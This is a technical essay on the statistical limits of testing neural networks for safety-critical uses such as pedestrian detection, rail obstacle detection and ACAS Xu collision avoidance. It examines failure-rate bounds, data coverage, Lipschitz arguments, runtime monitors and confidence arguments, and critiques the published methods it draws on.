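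Small errors in the operating proportions can greatly change the overall failure rate when failures cluster in rare conditions. The pedestrian detector does worst on unlit roads. If these make up 3 percent of use instead of 1, and daytime driving 88 percent instead of 90, the overall miss rate roughly doubles, from 0.38 to 0.78 percent. The tests of representativeness described earlier would not catch this error, because they compare the data with a target and here the target is wrong.

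Errors in the labels limit how low a failure rate a test can support. If labellers overlook one pedestrian in a thousand, and the network misses the same hard-to-see people, those misses count as passes. The team could run 300,000 tests with no recorded failures and report a bound of 10⁻⁵ for a network whose true failure rate is 100 times higher. According to *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), the safety standard ANSI/UL 4600 suggests counting even a right answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason, for example if it recognises a hat only because there is a face underneath.

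The count of failure-free tests restarts from zero after any retraining. The world can also change while the network stays the same. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that extrapolating from tests assumes the future will be like the past, an assumption the developer has to justify separately.

### From a system target to a limit per image

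A system rarely acts on a single image, so engineers have to translate its safety target into a requirement on the network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does this for the runway sign detector. The safety assessment allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000. The network processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the software confirms the sign if at least six of them are hits.

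The paper treats the 12 results as independent, with a miss probability *m* for each image. The detector fails if there are seven or more misses, so

failure probability = Σ C(12, *i*) × *m*ⁱ × (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the limit at *m* = 12.4 percent, and the paper sets the requirement at 10 percent to leave a margin. To check the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of a larger error, it calculates that the team needs 26,393 independent images. That is a practical number, and the requirement of 10 percent is one that a network could plausibly meet.

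Both require independence, and consecutive images of one sign are not independent. Suppose one sign in a hundred is dirty and the network misses it in 90 percent of images, while it misses other signs in 9.2 percent. The average miss rate is still 10 percent, so the network meets the requirement. But the detector would fail to detect nearly every dirty sign, or about 1 percent of all signs, which is 50 times the limit.

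The paper acknowledges that the images are correlated. It defends the model as a way to set requirements, not to verify them, and calls for verification with correlated data. But the dirty signs are a counterexample to its claim that a network that meets the requirements will meet the safety target "by construction". A more direct test would count whole approaches to a sign. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

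### Estimating the remaining error in rail obstacle detection

Peleska and colleagues study freight trains that run without a driver on open track at up to 120 km/h. They concentrate on missed obstacles, because a false alarm only stops the train unnecessarily. Their design uses several redundant camera channels and falls back to a safe state if the channels disagree. They calculate that this design can stay below 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour even if each classifier misses 4 percent of obstacles. They consider 10⁻¹² an unreasonable target for a single classifier, because no current training method can guarantee an error rate below about 1 percent.

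This also depends on independence, here between channels. If three classifiers each miss 4 percent of obstacles independently, all three miss the same obstacle in 0.0064 percent of cases. If fog blinds all three cameras, the figure is much closer to 4 percent.

To check the 4 percent, Peleska and colleagues first describe a plain random test. The engineer shows the network *n* images of obstacles and measures the share *p* that it misses. The true miss rate could be higher by a margin of

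*e* = 1/(2*n*) + *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *z* is 3.09 for 99.9 percent confidence. With *p* at 4 percent, getting the margin down to 0.1 percentage points takes 367,702 images.

They prefer another method because they doubt that anyone can justify assuming the images are independent. Engineers might pick obstacles that look different to people but that the network processes in much the same way. This is a fair objection to images that engineers select by type, but it does not apply to images drawn at random from operation, which are independent however the network processes them.

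Their preferred method divides the input space according to the network's own behaviour. Two images with the same label belong to the same class if a path of gradual pixel changes leads from one to the other without changing the network's answer along the way. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the classes that occur in the training and validation images, and estimate how often an image falls into each.
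2. Choose a batch size large enough for a random batch to contain every class of error. This is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to get every coupon.
3. Run several batches, calculate the share of misses in each, and derive an upper limit from the average and the spread. If an image falls into a new class, enlarge the batches and continue.
4. Simulate the same test with an additional, unknown class, and find how rare that class would have to be for a batch to miss it.

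Their worked example uses invented figures. Ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, give 55 combinations. With three classes per combination, there are 165 classes of missed obstacle and 165 of false alarm, each with a probability of 0.00012. Finding them all would take 52,617 images on average, and in simulations a batch of 90,000 was always enough. Five batches, or 450,000 images, give a miss rate of 2 percent with an upper limit of about 2.1 percent. A hidden class with a probability of 10⁻⁴ would have appeared in every batch. At 10⁻⁵, one of the five simulated batches missed it, so they take 10⁻⁵ as the most that an undetected class could contribute. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the method, based this last estimate on the coupon collector's problem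 too.

The classes contribute less to these numbers than the procedure suggests. The estimated miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of images, as in the plain test. The limit for undetected classes also follows from the 3/*n* rule. If none of 450,000 images falls into a new class, all the undetected classes together have a probability of at most about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵. The classes do provide a definition of "new" that comes from the network, so the team can notice when its tests are still turning up unfamiliar behaviour.

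The example also counts misses per image, not per obstacle. Half of its images contain no obstacle, so misses in 2 percent of all images mean that the network misses 4 percent of obstacles. The upper limit then corresponds to about 4.2 percent of obstacles. If the tolerable 4 percent is a rate per obstacle, as it is in the plain test, the network narrowly fails.

Peleska and colleagues had no public data set of railway obstacles, so they tested only the search for classes, using handwritten digits. They treated 0, 1 and 2 as obstacles and the other digits as clear track. The search found five classes. The network missed six "obstacles" in 60,000 training images but 52 in 10,000 test images. About three in ten images showed an "obstacle", so the network missed roughly 1.7 percent of those in the test set. They conclude that the network is suitable for a freight train's obstacle detection system,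 but an experiment with digits cannot support that. It shows at most that the search is fast enough for small greyscale images.

### Can an image data set ever be large enough?

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that no realistic number of images can support a failure rate in most applications, because developers do not collect images at random. They take what a search engine returns or what their drivers happen to record, and usually fill a quota for each category. For a sample of *n* images from a population of *N*, they give the expected squared error of the measured accuracy as

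E[*ρ*²] × (*N* − 1)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *σ*².

Here *σ*² is the variance of the network's results over the population, which is at most ¼, and *ρ* is the correlation between whether an image is in the sample and whether the network gets it right. In a random sample, *ρ* is nearly zero and the error shrinks as *n* grows. If the sample isn't random, *ρ* is unknown and nobody can estimate it from the sample alone. The worst-case error then does not depend on *n*, as long as the sample is less than half of the population.

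In their example, with a correlation of 0.1, even a sample of half the population would have a typical error of 5 percentage points, no better than 100 images drawn at random. If the population were 10²⁰ images, that sample would contain 5 × 10¹⁹. They also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

The usual remedy is to reweight the sample, as with the foggy nights earlier. Goldman and Tsotsos object that this requires outside data on the whole population, such as a census, which does not exist for images. Reweighting also works only if every image had some chance of selection, and images that were never online had none. It also cannot correct a bias within a category. For example, if drivers photograph foggy nights only on roads they know well, giving those images more weight does not add images of other roads.

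The conclusion that a team would need half of all images is weaker than the rest of the argument. It depends on the correlation of 0.1, and by the argument's own bound a small sample cannot have so large a correlation. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, the limit is about 0.000003. The argument is right that selection bias sets a minimum error, which collecting more images in the same way does not lower. If a team's images are easier than those encountered in use and make the miss rate look 2 percentage points too low, ten million of them will give the same wrong answer as ten thousand, with a narrower confidence interval.

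"Never" is also too strong for systems with a fixed camera and a known area of use. Goldman and Tsotsos accept an exception for a hospital that tests a network on every X-ray it takes in a year, provided that its X-rays change little from year to year and it makes no claim about other hospitals. A rail operator could similarly record at random moments on every train on one line. That sample would support a claim about that line, but probably not about the rare obstacles that matter most, because a year of recordings might contain very few of them.

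### What to add when testing is not enough

Aviation's targets are far beyond what even a perfect random sample could support. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a catastrophic failure should not occur in the 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of an aircraft type's whole life, which implies a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Without other information, *n* hours of failure-free testing give only even odds of another *n* failure-free hours. Even that much assurance for 10⁹ hours would take about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running in parallel. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 percent confidence would take three times as long, by the 3/*n* rule.

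Aircraft do meet such targets, because their developers also examine the design and the code until they have good reason to believe that there are few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to combine that belief with testing, using conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 95 percent confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* hours without a failure likely.

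They then reduce the requirement by "bootstrapping". In its first year, a new aircraft type might fly only 10⁵ hours in total, so 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to begin. Each year's experience then supports the next year, when the type flies more hours. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, criticises bootstrapping that relies on testing and experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that bootstrapping needs the prior confidence, and that early users bear a higher risk.

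The guarantee comes mostly from prior confidence that the system has no faults. If there is a 95 percent chance that it has none, then before any testing there is at least a 95 percent chance that it will run for 10*n* hours without a failure. After *n* hours of testing without a failure, that minimum rises only to about 96 percent. Justifying the prior confidence requires an understanding of the design that Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for neural networks at present, so this argument can't currently be used for them. Goldman and Tsotsos would like evaluation to focus on how a network reaches its decisions, which would require much the same understanding.

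In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore recommend treating the network as an untrusted black box and checking it from outside while it runs. Where possible, the check is conventional software simple enough to analyse fully. For example, a guard could keep a car slow enough to stop within the distance its radar reports clear. Several different layers of protection should ensure that no single failure causes an accident. Perception is harder to check, because a guard that has to recognise pedestrians probably needs a neural network too. In that case, they recommend one as different as possible from the main network.

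Testing a network and its guard separately takes far fewer demands than testing the whole system. If the network fails in one demand in 10,000 and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those failures, the system fails once in ten million demands. Testing the whole system to that level takes 30 million demands, while testing the parts separately takes 30,000 for the network and 3,000 for the guard. But the separate tests are enough only if the guard works as well when the network fails as it does at other times. Checking this directly would mean testing the guard on 3,000 network failures, and at one failure in 10,000 demands, collecting them would take 30 million demands.

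## Why can a network fail inside a covered region?

A network can fail inside a region that the data cover. When Cody and colleagues rotated digits by 90 degrees, their network misread about four in five of the images that counted as covered. A safety case therefore can't infer from coverage alone that the network will behave safely throughout a region. It also needs a premise about how quickly the network's error can change from one input to another.

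### When the inference is valid

Suppose a network estimates how many seconds a car needs to stop, based on its speed, its load and the slope of the road. Engineers have scaled each input to run from 0 to 1. If the network's error changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs, and every point in the region lies within a distance *e* of a sample that the network gets exactly right, then everywhere in the region

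error ≤ *L* × *e*.

If *L* is 2 seconds and *e* is 0.05, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.1 seconds. *L* is a Lipschitz constant.

If the network is also slightly wrong on the samples, the largest of those errors is added to the bound. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses this version for robots that plan with a learned model of their own motion. In its one-dimensional example, no point is more than 0.363 from a sample, *L* is 0.192 and the largest error on a sample is 0.116, so the error is at most 0.192 × 0.363 + 0.116 ≈ 0.186.

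Good coverage makes *e* small but doesn't limit *L*. The error depends on the correct outputs as well as the network, and nobody knows the correct outputs between the samples, so engineers have to estimate *L*. Knuth and colleagues calculate the steepest slope in each of many batches of sampled pairs, fit a statistical distribution to these maxima and use a cautious upper limit as the estimate. This estimate is high enough with a chosen probability, but only in the limit of very large batches. Their full guarantee needs three such estimates, so it holds with a probability of about 86 percent if each has 95 percent confidence.

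A large *L* quickly uses up a safety margin. In an example from *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), a network's output must stay between −10 and 10, and engineers have shown that it stays between 1 and 8 over some region. If *L* is 100, extending the region by 0.02 widens the guaranteed range by 2 at each end, to between −1 and 10, and any further extension loses the guarantee.

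For a detector that outputs "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", the error jumps between 0 and 1, so no constant *L* limits how fast it changes with distance. Engineers can instead apply the same argument to the scores behind the output. If the score for "pedestrian" exceeds the score for "no pedestrian" by *m* at a tested input, and this margin changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the output stays the same within a distance of *m*/*L* from that input. The output is correct throughout that region only if the right answer also stays the same there.

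In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) prove a related bound without assuming that the data are random. It applies when the model is the simplest function, by a precise measure, that fits the training data exactly. The squared error on new data is at most the product of two factors. The first is how much functions that are zero on all the training inputs can vary at the new inputs, and better coverage reduces it. The second is how far the model would have to change to fit the new data as well. This depends on the correct outputs for the new inputs, so it cannot be determined from the inputs alone.

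### What closeness costs

To have a sample close to every possible input, a team needs samples in every small cell of the input space. With cells of side 0.1, three input variables give 10³ = 1,000 cells, which are easy to fill. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 input variables and gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

Putting a sample in each of those cells would still not bring every image close to a sample. With three inputs, the corner of a cell is 0.09 from its centre. With 784 inputs, small differences in many pixels add up, and the corner is 1.4 from the centre, which is more than the whole range of any one pixel.

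*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives a bound for certifying a controller from samples. Part of the error in this bound comes from the gaps between samples. With *d* inputs, halving that part takes 2^(*d*+2) times as many samples, which is 32 times as many for three inputs and more than 10²³⁶ times as many for the small image.

Very smooth functions are an exception. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for some classes of them, the error shrinks at a known rate as data accumulate, even if the inputs in use differ greatly from the training inputs. Extra dimensions can help if the function is smoother in them. The result is meant for scientific computing and doesn't help with a pedestrian detector, whose correct output changes abruptly when someone steps out from behind a van.

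### Checking every input

When a network has few input variables, engineers can sometimes replace sampling with proof. A verification program takes a box of inputs at once and either proves that none leads to a forbidden output or finds one that does.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes a neural version of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The original checks of ten safety properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2023 competition allowed about two minutes per check.

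*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a way to check the ACAS Xu networks against a complete specification, the large lookup table of advice that they compress. The method divides the input space into boxes along the table's grid and checks whether the network's possible advice in each box matches the table. Where it doesn't, a "safety net" corrects the network, so the combined system agrees with the table over the whole domain.

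That guarantee is only as good as the specification, and matching single decisions may not be enough. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) concluded that the network was unsafe by analysing the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's next position and therefore the network's next input. A team that already has a table may not need a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the same tables compactly without approximation error.

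Verification is much harder for networks that process camera images. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), exact verification is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case, and it becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Even with faster programs, the specification would still be missing, because no lookup table lists the right answer for every image of a street.

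### Conditions missing from the description

The distance argument assumes that the distance reflects every relevant factor. The four parameters used to describe the rotated digits did not include the angle, so an upright digit and a rotated one could have the same description. Similarly, the network that estimates stopping times does not take wetness as an input, so a wet road and a dry one are the same point in its input space.

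Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, simulated the consequences with a cart on a track. A planner chooses the cart's moves using a model of how the cart responds, and the model passes its acceptance test if it reproduces a set of random runs. A small reward lies to the left and a larger one to the right, behind a wall. A model that omits the wall is exactly right everywhere else. With the wall at its furthest position, only 0.24 percent of random runs hit it, so a test of 100 independent runs would miss it 79 percent of the time.

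The planner then exposed the fault that the tests had missed. It drove right in every episode, so the cart stayed pinned against the wall and lost almost all of the reward it could have earned. The tests used random runs, which covered one region well enough to rule out such a fault there in any reasonably smooth model, but only 1.9 percent of the planner's queries fell in that region.

In a further experiment, language models wrote programs to model the cart from sampled runs. If no run in the sample touched the wall, the resulting program had no wall and still passed the test. If some runs did, GPT-5.x models worked out the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts across two one-dimensional simulations. But when the obstacle was a region in a plane, none of 156 attempts recovered it, even though the samples included contacts with it. The tests would have the same gap if the cart's model were a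 neural network instead of a program, but the success rates may not carry over.

### Sharp changes inside a cell

If *L* is small, a large error cannot be confined to a tiny region. Aguilar Martín proves that if two models with a limited *L* differ greatly at one point, they also differ noticeably throughout a ball around it. This result does not apply to the wall, because the wall stops the cart instantly and no finite *L* describes that.

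Most neural networks have a finite *L*, but it can be very large when there are many inputs. For example, a neuron might add up 784 pixels with weights of +1 or −1. Changing one pixel by 0.01 changes the sum by 0.01, but changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight changes the sum by 7.84. A person would hardly see the difference in the image. Adversarial examples rely on this kind of sensitivity. They are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that make the network misread them, often with high confidence, even though they look ordinary to people.

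*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) estimated how often a network was wrong within small cells, each drawn around one of a sample of images. The cells were small enough that every image in a cell should have the same label. For networks trained in the normal way on handwritten digits and small photographs, the average error rate within cells was higher than the error rate on ordinary test images, but it was lower for simple data with only two inputs.

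Adversarial training, which adds such altered images to the development data, reduced the errors within cells, but it can make a network worse at its ordinary task. For a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81.

Most cars are not under attack, and random changes in a scene will rarely match the exact pattern that causes an error. These are good reasons to expect a low failure rate, which depends on how often each input occurs. They don't support the claim that the network is safe throughout the region, because even one small group of inputs that causes errors makes it false.

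### Shortcuts that the test data share

*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) examines what a pedestrian detector responds to. In traffic, parked objects and pushchairs often hide people's legs, so the detector has to recognise people who are partly hidden. The usual evidence that it can would come from a test set that includes such people.

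Burton and colleagues trained a network on CityPersons, a collection of street scenes, and looked for feature maps (groups of neurons that scan the image for one pattern) that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. The ten feature maps they list were active for 80 to 85 percent of pedestrians before masking and 5 to 25 percent after. They conclude that a network can score well overall on a test set without the test revealing an "undue focus on lower body".

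The experiment doesn't show that the detector fails when it can't see legs. The researchers picked these maps because they respond to the lower body, so masking it was almost certain to reduce their response. Other maps may respond to heads and shoulders. In the researchers' example image, the detector still finds a woman whose lower half is masked. A direct test would compare the share of pedestrians the detector misses with and without the mask.

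Their wider point, that test data probably share the biases of the training data, still holds, as in the scratched lens example. If nearly everyone in both sets has visible legs, a detector that relies on legs will pass, even if both sets fully cover weather, light and road type. Adding "legs hidden" to the list of conditions would reveal the gap, but someone first has to suspect that hidden legs matter.

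### Conditions that change after deployment

Coverage describes the data at the time it was measured. The things that the listed conditions refer to can change later, even if the list stays the same. Suppose a detector's data cover cyclists in every kind of weather, and a few years later electric scooters become common in the city. Labellers might still label scooter riders as "cyclist", so coverage would remain at 100 percent even if the data included no scooters.

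A laboratory test with digits shows a comparable effect. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on ten printed images of each digit. The training data covered all ten digits, but the network recognised seven fairly well and did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher for printed digits that the network processed in much the same way as the handwritten ones.

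One option is to monitor the system in use and act when its inputs become unfamiliar. Knuth and colleagues build this into the planner by restricting it to states and controls within a fixed distance of the training data. They tested the method on a quadrotor and a robot arm. When a planner used the same learned model without these safeguards, the system could stray from its planned path and become unsafe.

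Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, propose a monitor for self-parking cars. They argue that a safety case written before deployment can quickly become obsolete. Their monitor measures conditions such as fog, rain, light and speed, and feeds them into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The Bayesian network then estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly at that moment, and how uncertain that estimate is.

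This monitor would react to thick fog but not to scooters on a clear day, because scooters don't change any of the conditions it measures. A monitor that compares images with the training data is more likely to detect the scooters. Neither monitor helps much when the network has learned a shortcut, because people with visible legs are typical of the training data.

### Data collected to raise the figure

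A team that has to reach a coverage target will be tempted to collect whatever data raises the coverage figure with the least effort. Even if nobody cheats, the figure then becomes a less reliable indicator of the network's behaviour.

Two of the earlier experiments illustrate this. Uncovered digits made Cody and colleagues' training sample worse, and the tests that Harel-Canada and colleagues generated for neuron coverage could become less natural.

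A team can protect itself by keeping a randomly collected test set that it doesn't use to reach the coverage target. If coverage rises but results on that set don't improve, the new data are probably filling cells without improving the network much.

### Does "inside the data" mean anything for images?

People often explain a network's failures by saying that it works between its training examples but not beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tests this idea by defining interpolation as prediction on an input inside the convex hull of the training samples, and extrapolation as prediction on an input outside it.

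One theorem concerns points drawn uniformly at random from a *d*-dimensional ball. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of *N* earlier points if *N* is above 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and almost certainly outside it if *N* is below. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion samples.

Even if real images lie near a surface with few dimensions, new images can still fall outside the hull of earlier ones. Balestriero and colleagues show with artificial data that points along a single curve usually fall outside the hull of earlier points if the curve bends through many dimensions. They then tested real images, using 10, 20 or 30 features chosen at random from the 512 that a trained network, ResNet18, computes. The table shows the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

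| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With all 512 features, almost every test image would be outside the hull. Networks still do well on these images, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull is a poor indicator of performance and call for better geometric definitions.

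Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that they looked in the wrong space. He trained an autoencoder to compress the 128 activations in a network's last hidden layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images fell inside the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They took the corners of a cube in many dimensions, none of which lies inside the hull of the others, and compressed them to two dimensions with eight common methods. Many corners then appeared to be surrounded by others. Compression can therefore place a point inside the hull of other points when it was outside in the original space. Bonnasse-Gahot's version is less open to this objection, because his compressed space keeps the information needed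 to produce the network's answer. But that space represents what the network has learned, so it can leave out a difference that should affect the answer but doesn't.

His more useful finding is that an image's distance to the nearest training image predicted errors much more reliably than whether it fell inside the hull. He could compare the two with 16 numbers because about half of the test images then fell inside. The network was more likely to get images wrong if they were far from any training image, even inside the hull, and it usually got images just outside the hull right.

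Other work also treats the hull as a poor boundary for safe use. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) finds many samples outside the hull in data with only 23 dimensions and over a million samples, and stresses that such samples need not be abnormal. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes that trusting a model only inside the hull may be too conservative.

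*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) adds a distinction that matters more for safety. It uses the term hyperpolation for cases where a new input differs from the data in a direction in which the data never vary. For example, a wet road is such a case if a team records only on dry roads. The recordings contain no trend in wetness to continue, whereas a speed above the recorded range at least continues a visible trend.

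For a safety case, "near the data" is a better description of an input than "inside the data", but nearness is still only a statistical guide to whether the network will be correct. Networks misclassify adversarial examples even though these are extremely close to training images.

### A definition of coverage for tasks with several steps

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define coverage by what a learner could infer from the data, without using distance at all. They study tasks in which one step feeds into another. Each input has three parts, and the right answer is

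*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃).

For example, *f*₁ might turn weather and time of day into a level of visibility, and *f*₂ might turn visibility and speed into a braking rule. Suppose that in the data, "rain, night" and "fog, day" lead to the same rule at 50 km/h, and never to different ones. A learner could conclude that the two are interchangeable. If the data also include the rule for "rain, night" at 80 km/h, the learner can infer the rule for "fog, day" at 80 km/h. That input counts as covered although it never appears in the data. The covered inputs are all those that can be reached from an observed input by a chain of such substitutions. A stricter version, *k*-coverage, treats two fragments as interchangeable only if they have at least *k* shared contexts, such as different speeds.

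Chang and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on tasks like this, with 50 possible values for each part and random tables for *f*₁ and *f*₂. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2 percent, no better than guessing, however long the models trained. They could not have done better, because a missing entry in a random table cannot be inferred from the other entries. The researchers acknowledge that real tasks have regularities that a model could use to generalise beyond coverage, so the result doesn't show that language models in general cannot do so.

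With 5,000 training examples, one shared context was enough to cover every test input with familiar steps, so an ideal learner would have made no mistakes on these inputs. The actual models needed more evidence and reached full accuracy only at around 20,000 examples. At 10,000, they learned inputs with many supporting contexts much faster than inputs with few, which still lagged behind after long training. The data required grew roughly as the number of possible values to the power of 2.26, so doubling the number of values took almost five times as many examples. Making the model about 20 times larger did not change this exponent.

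On one task, the models failed to generalise fully under normal training even with 50,000 training examples out of about 61,000 possible combinations. In this task, *x*₂ affects the answer twice, once through *f*₁ and once directly. "Rain, night" and "fog, day" are no longer interchangeable, even if visibility is the same, because the time of day also matters by itself. After extremely long training, one model reached 96 percent, but it had learned separate versions of the intermediate result for each value of *x*₂. Training the models to write out the intermediate step helped but did not solve the problem.

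The experiments used small models on artificial tasks, and a camera image does not divide neatly into three parts. Still, the results show that networks can fail on inputs their data cover, even when no missing condition, shortcut or attacker explains the failure. They also suggest that requiring only one example per combination is too weak a rule for development data.

### Recording the remaining doubt

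Burton and colleagues propose that a safety case should argue separately for the strength of its evidence. They call this a confidence argument. Its purpose is to justify a step that safety cases often leave unstated:

evidence from the test set meets its target ⇒ the network meets its safety requirement often enough.

Four questions apply to any piece of evidence: Can the test set reveal the relevant faults? Does the measurement relate to real performance? Do the samples represent the conditions of use? Do the results extend to untested inputs?

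Suppose a team reports that its test images cover 95 percent of all pairs of conditions. It could answer the first question by planting known faults in copies of the detector and counting how many the tests expose. To answer the second, it would need evidence that detectors tested with higher coverage miss fewer pedestrians on the road, and experiments so far offer little support for that. It could answer the third by comparing its images with traffic records. The fourth concerns the inference from coverage to safety, which the team cannot justify for a camera because it has no usable value of *L*.

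Writing this down gives a reviewer something specific to act on. If the team admits it has no evidence about pedestrians whose legs are hidden, the reviewer can ask for the masking test, require a radar that doesn't depend on seeing legs, or refuse approval for streets lined with parked cars. Writing it down does not make the detector safer, though, and Burton and colleagues give no rule for how much doubt is acceptable.
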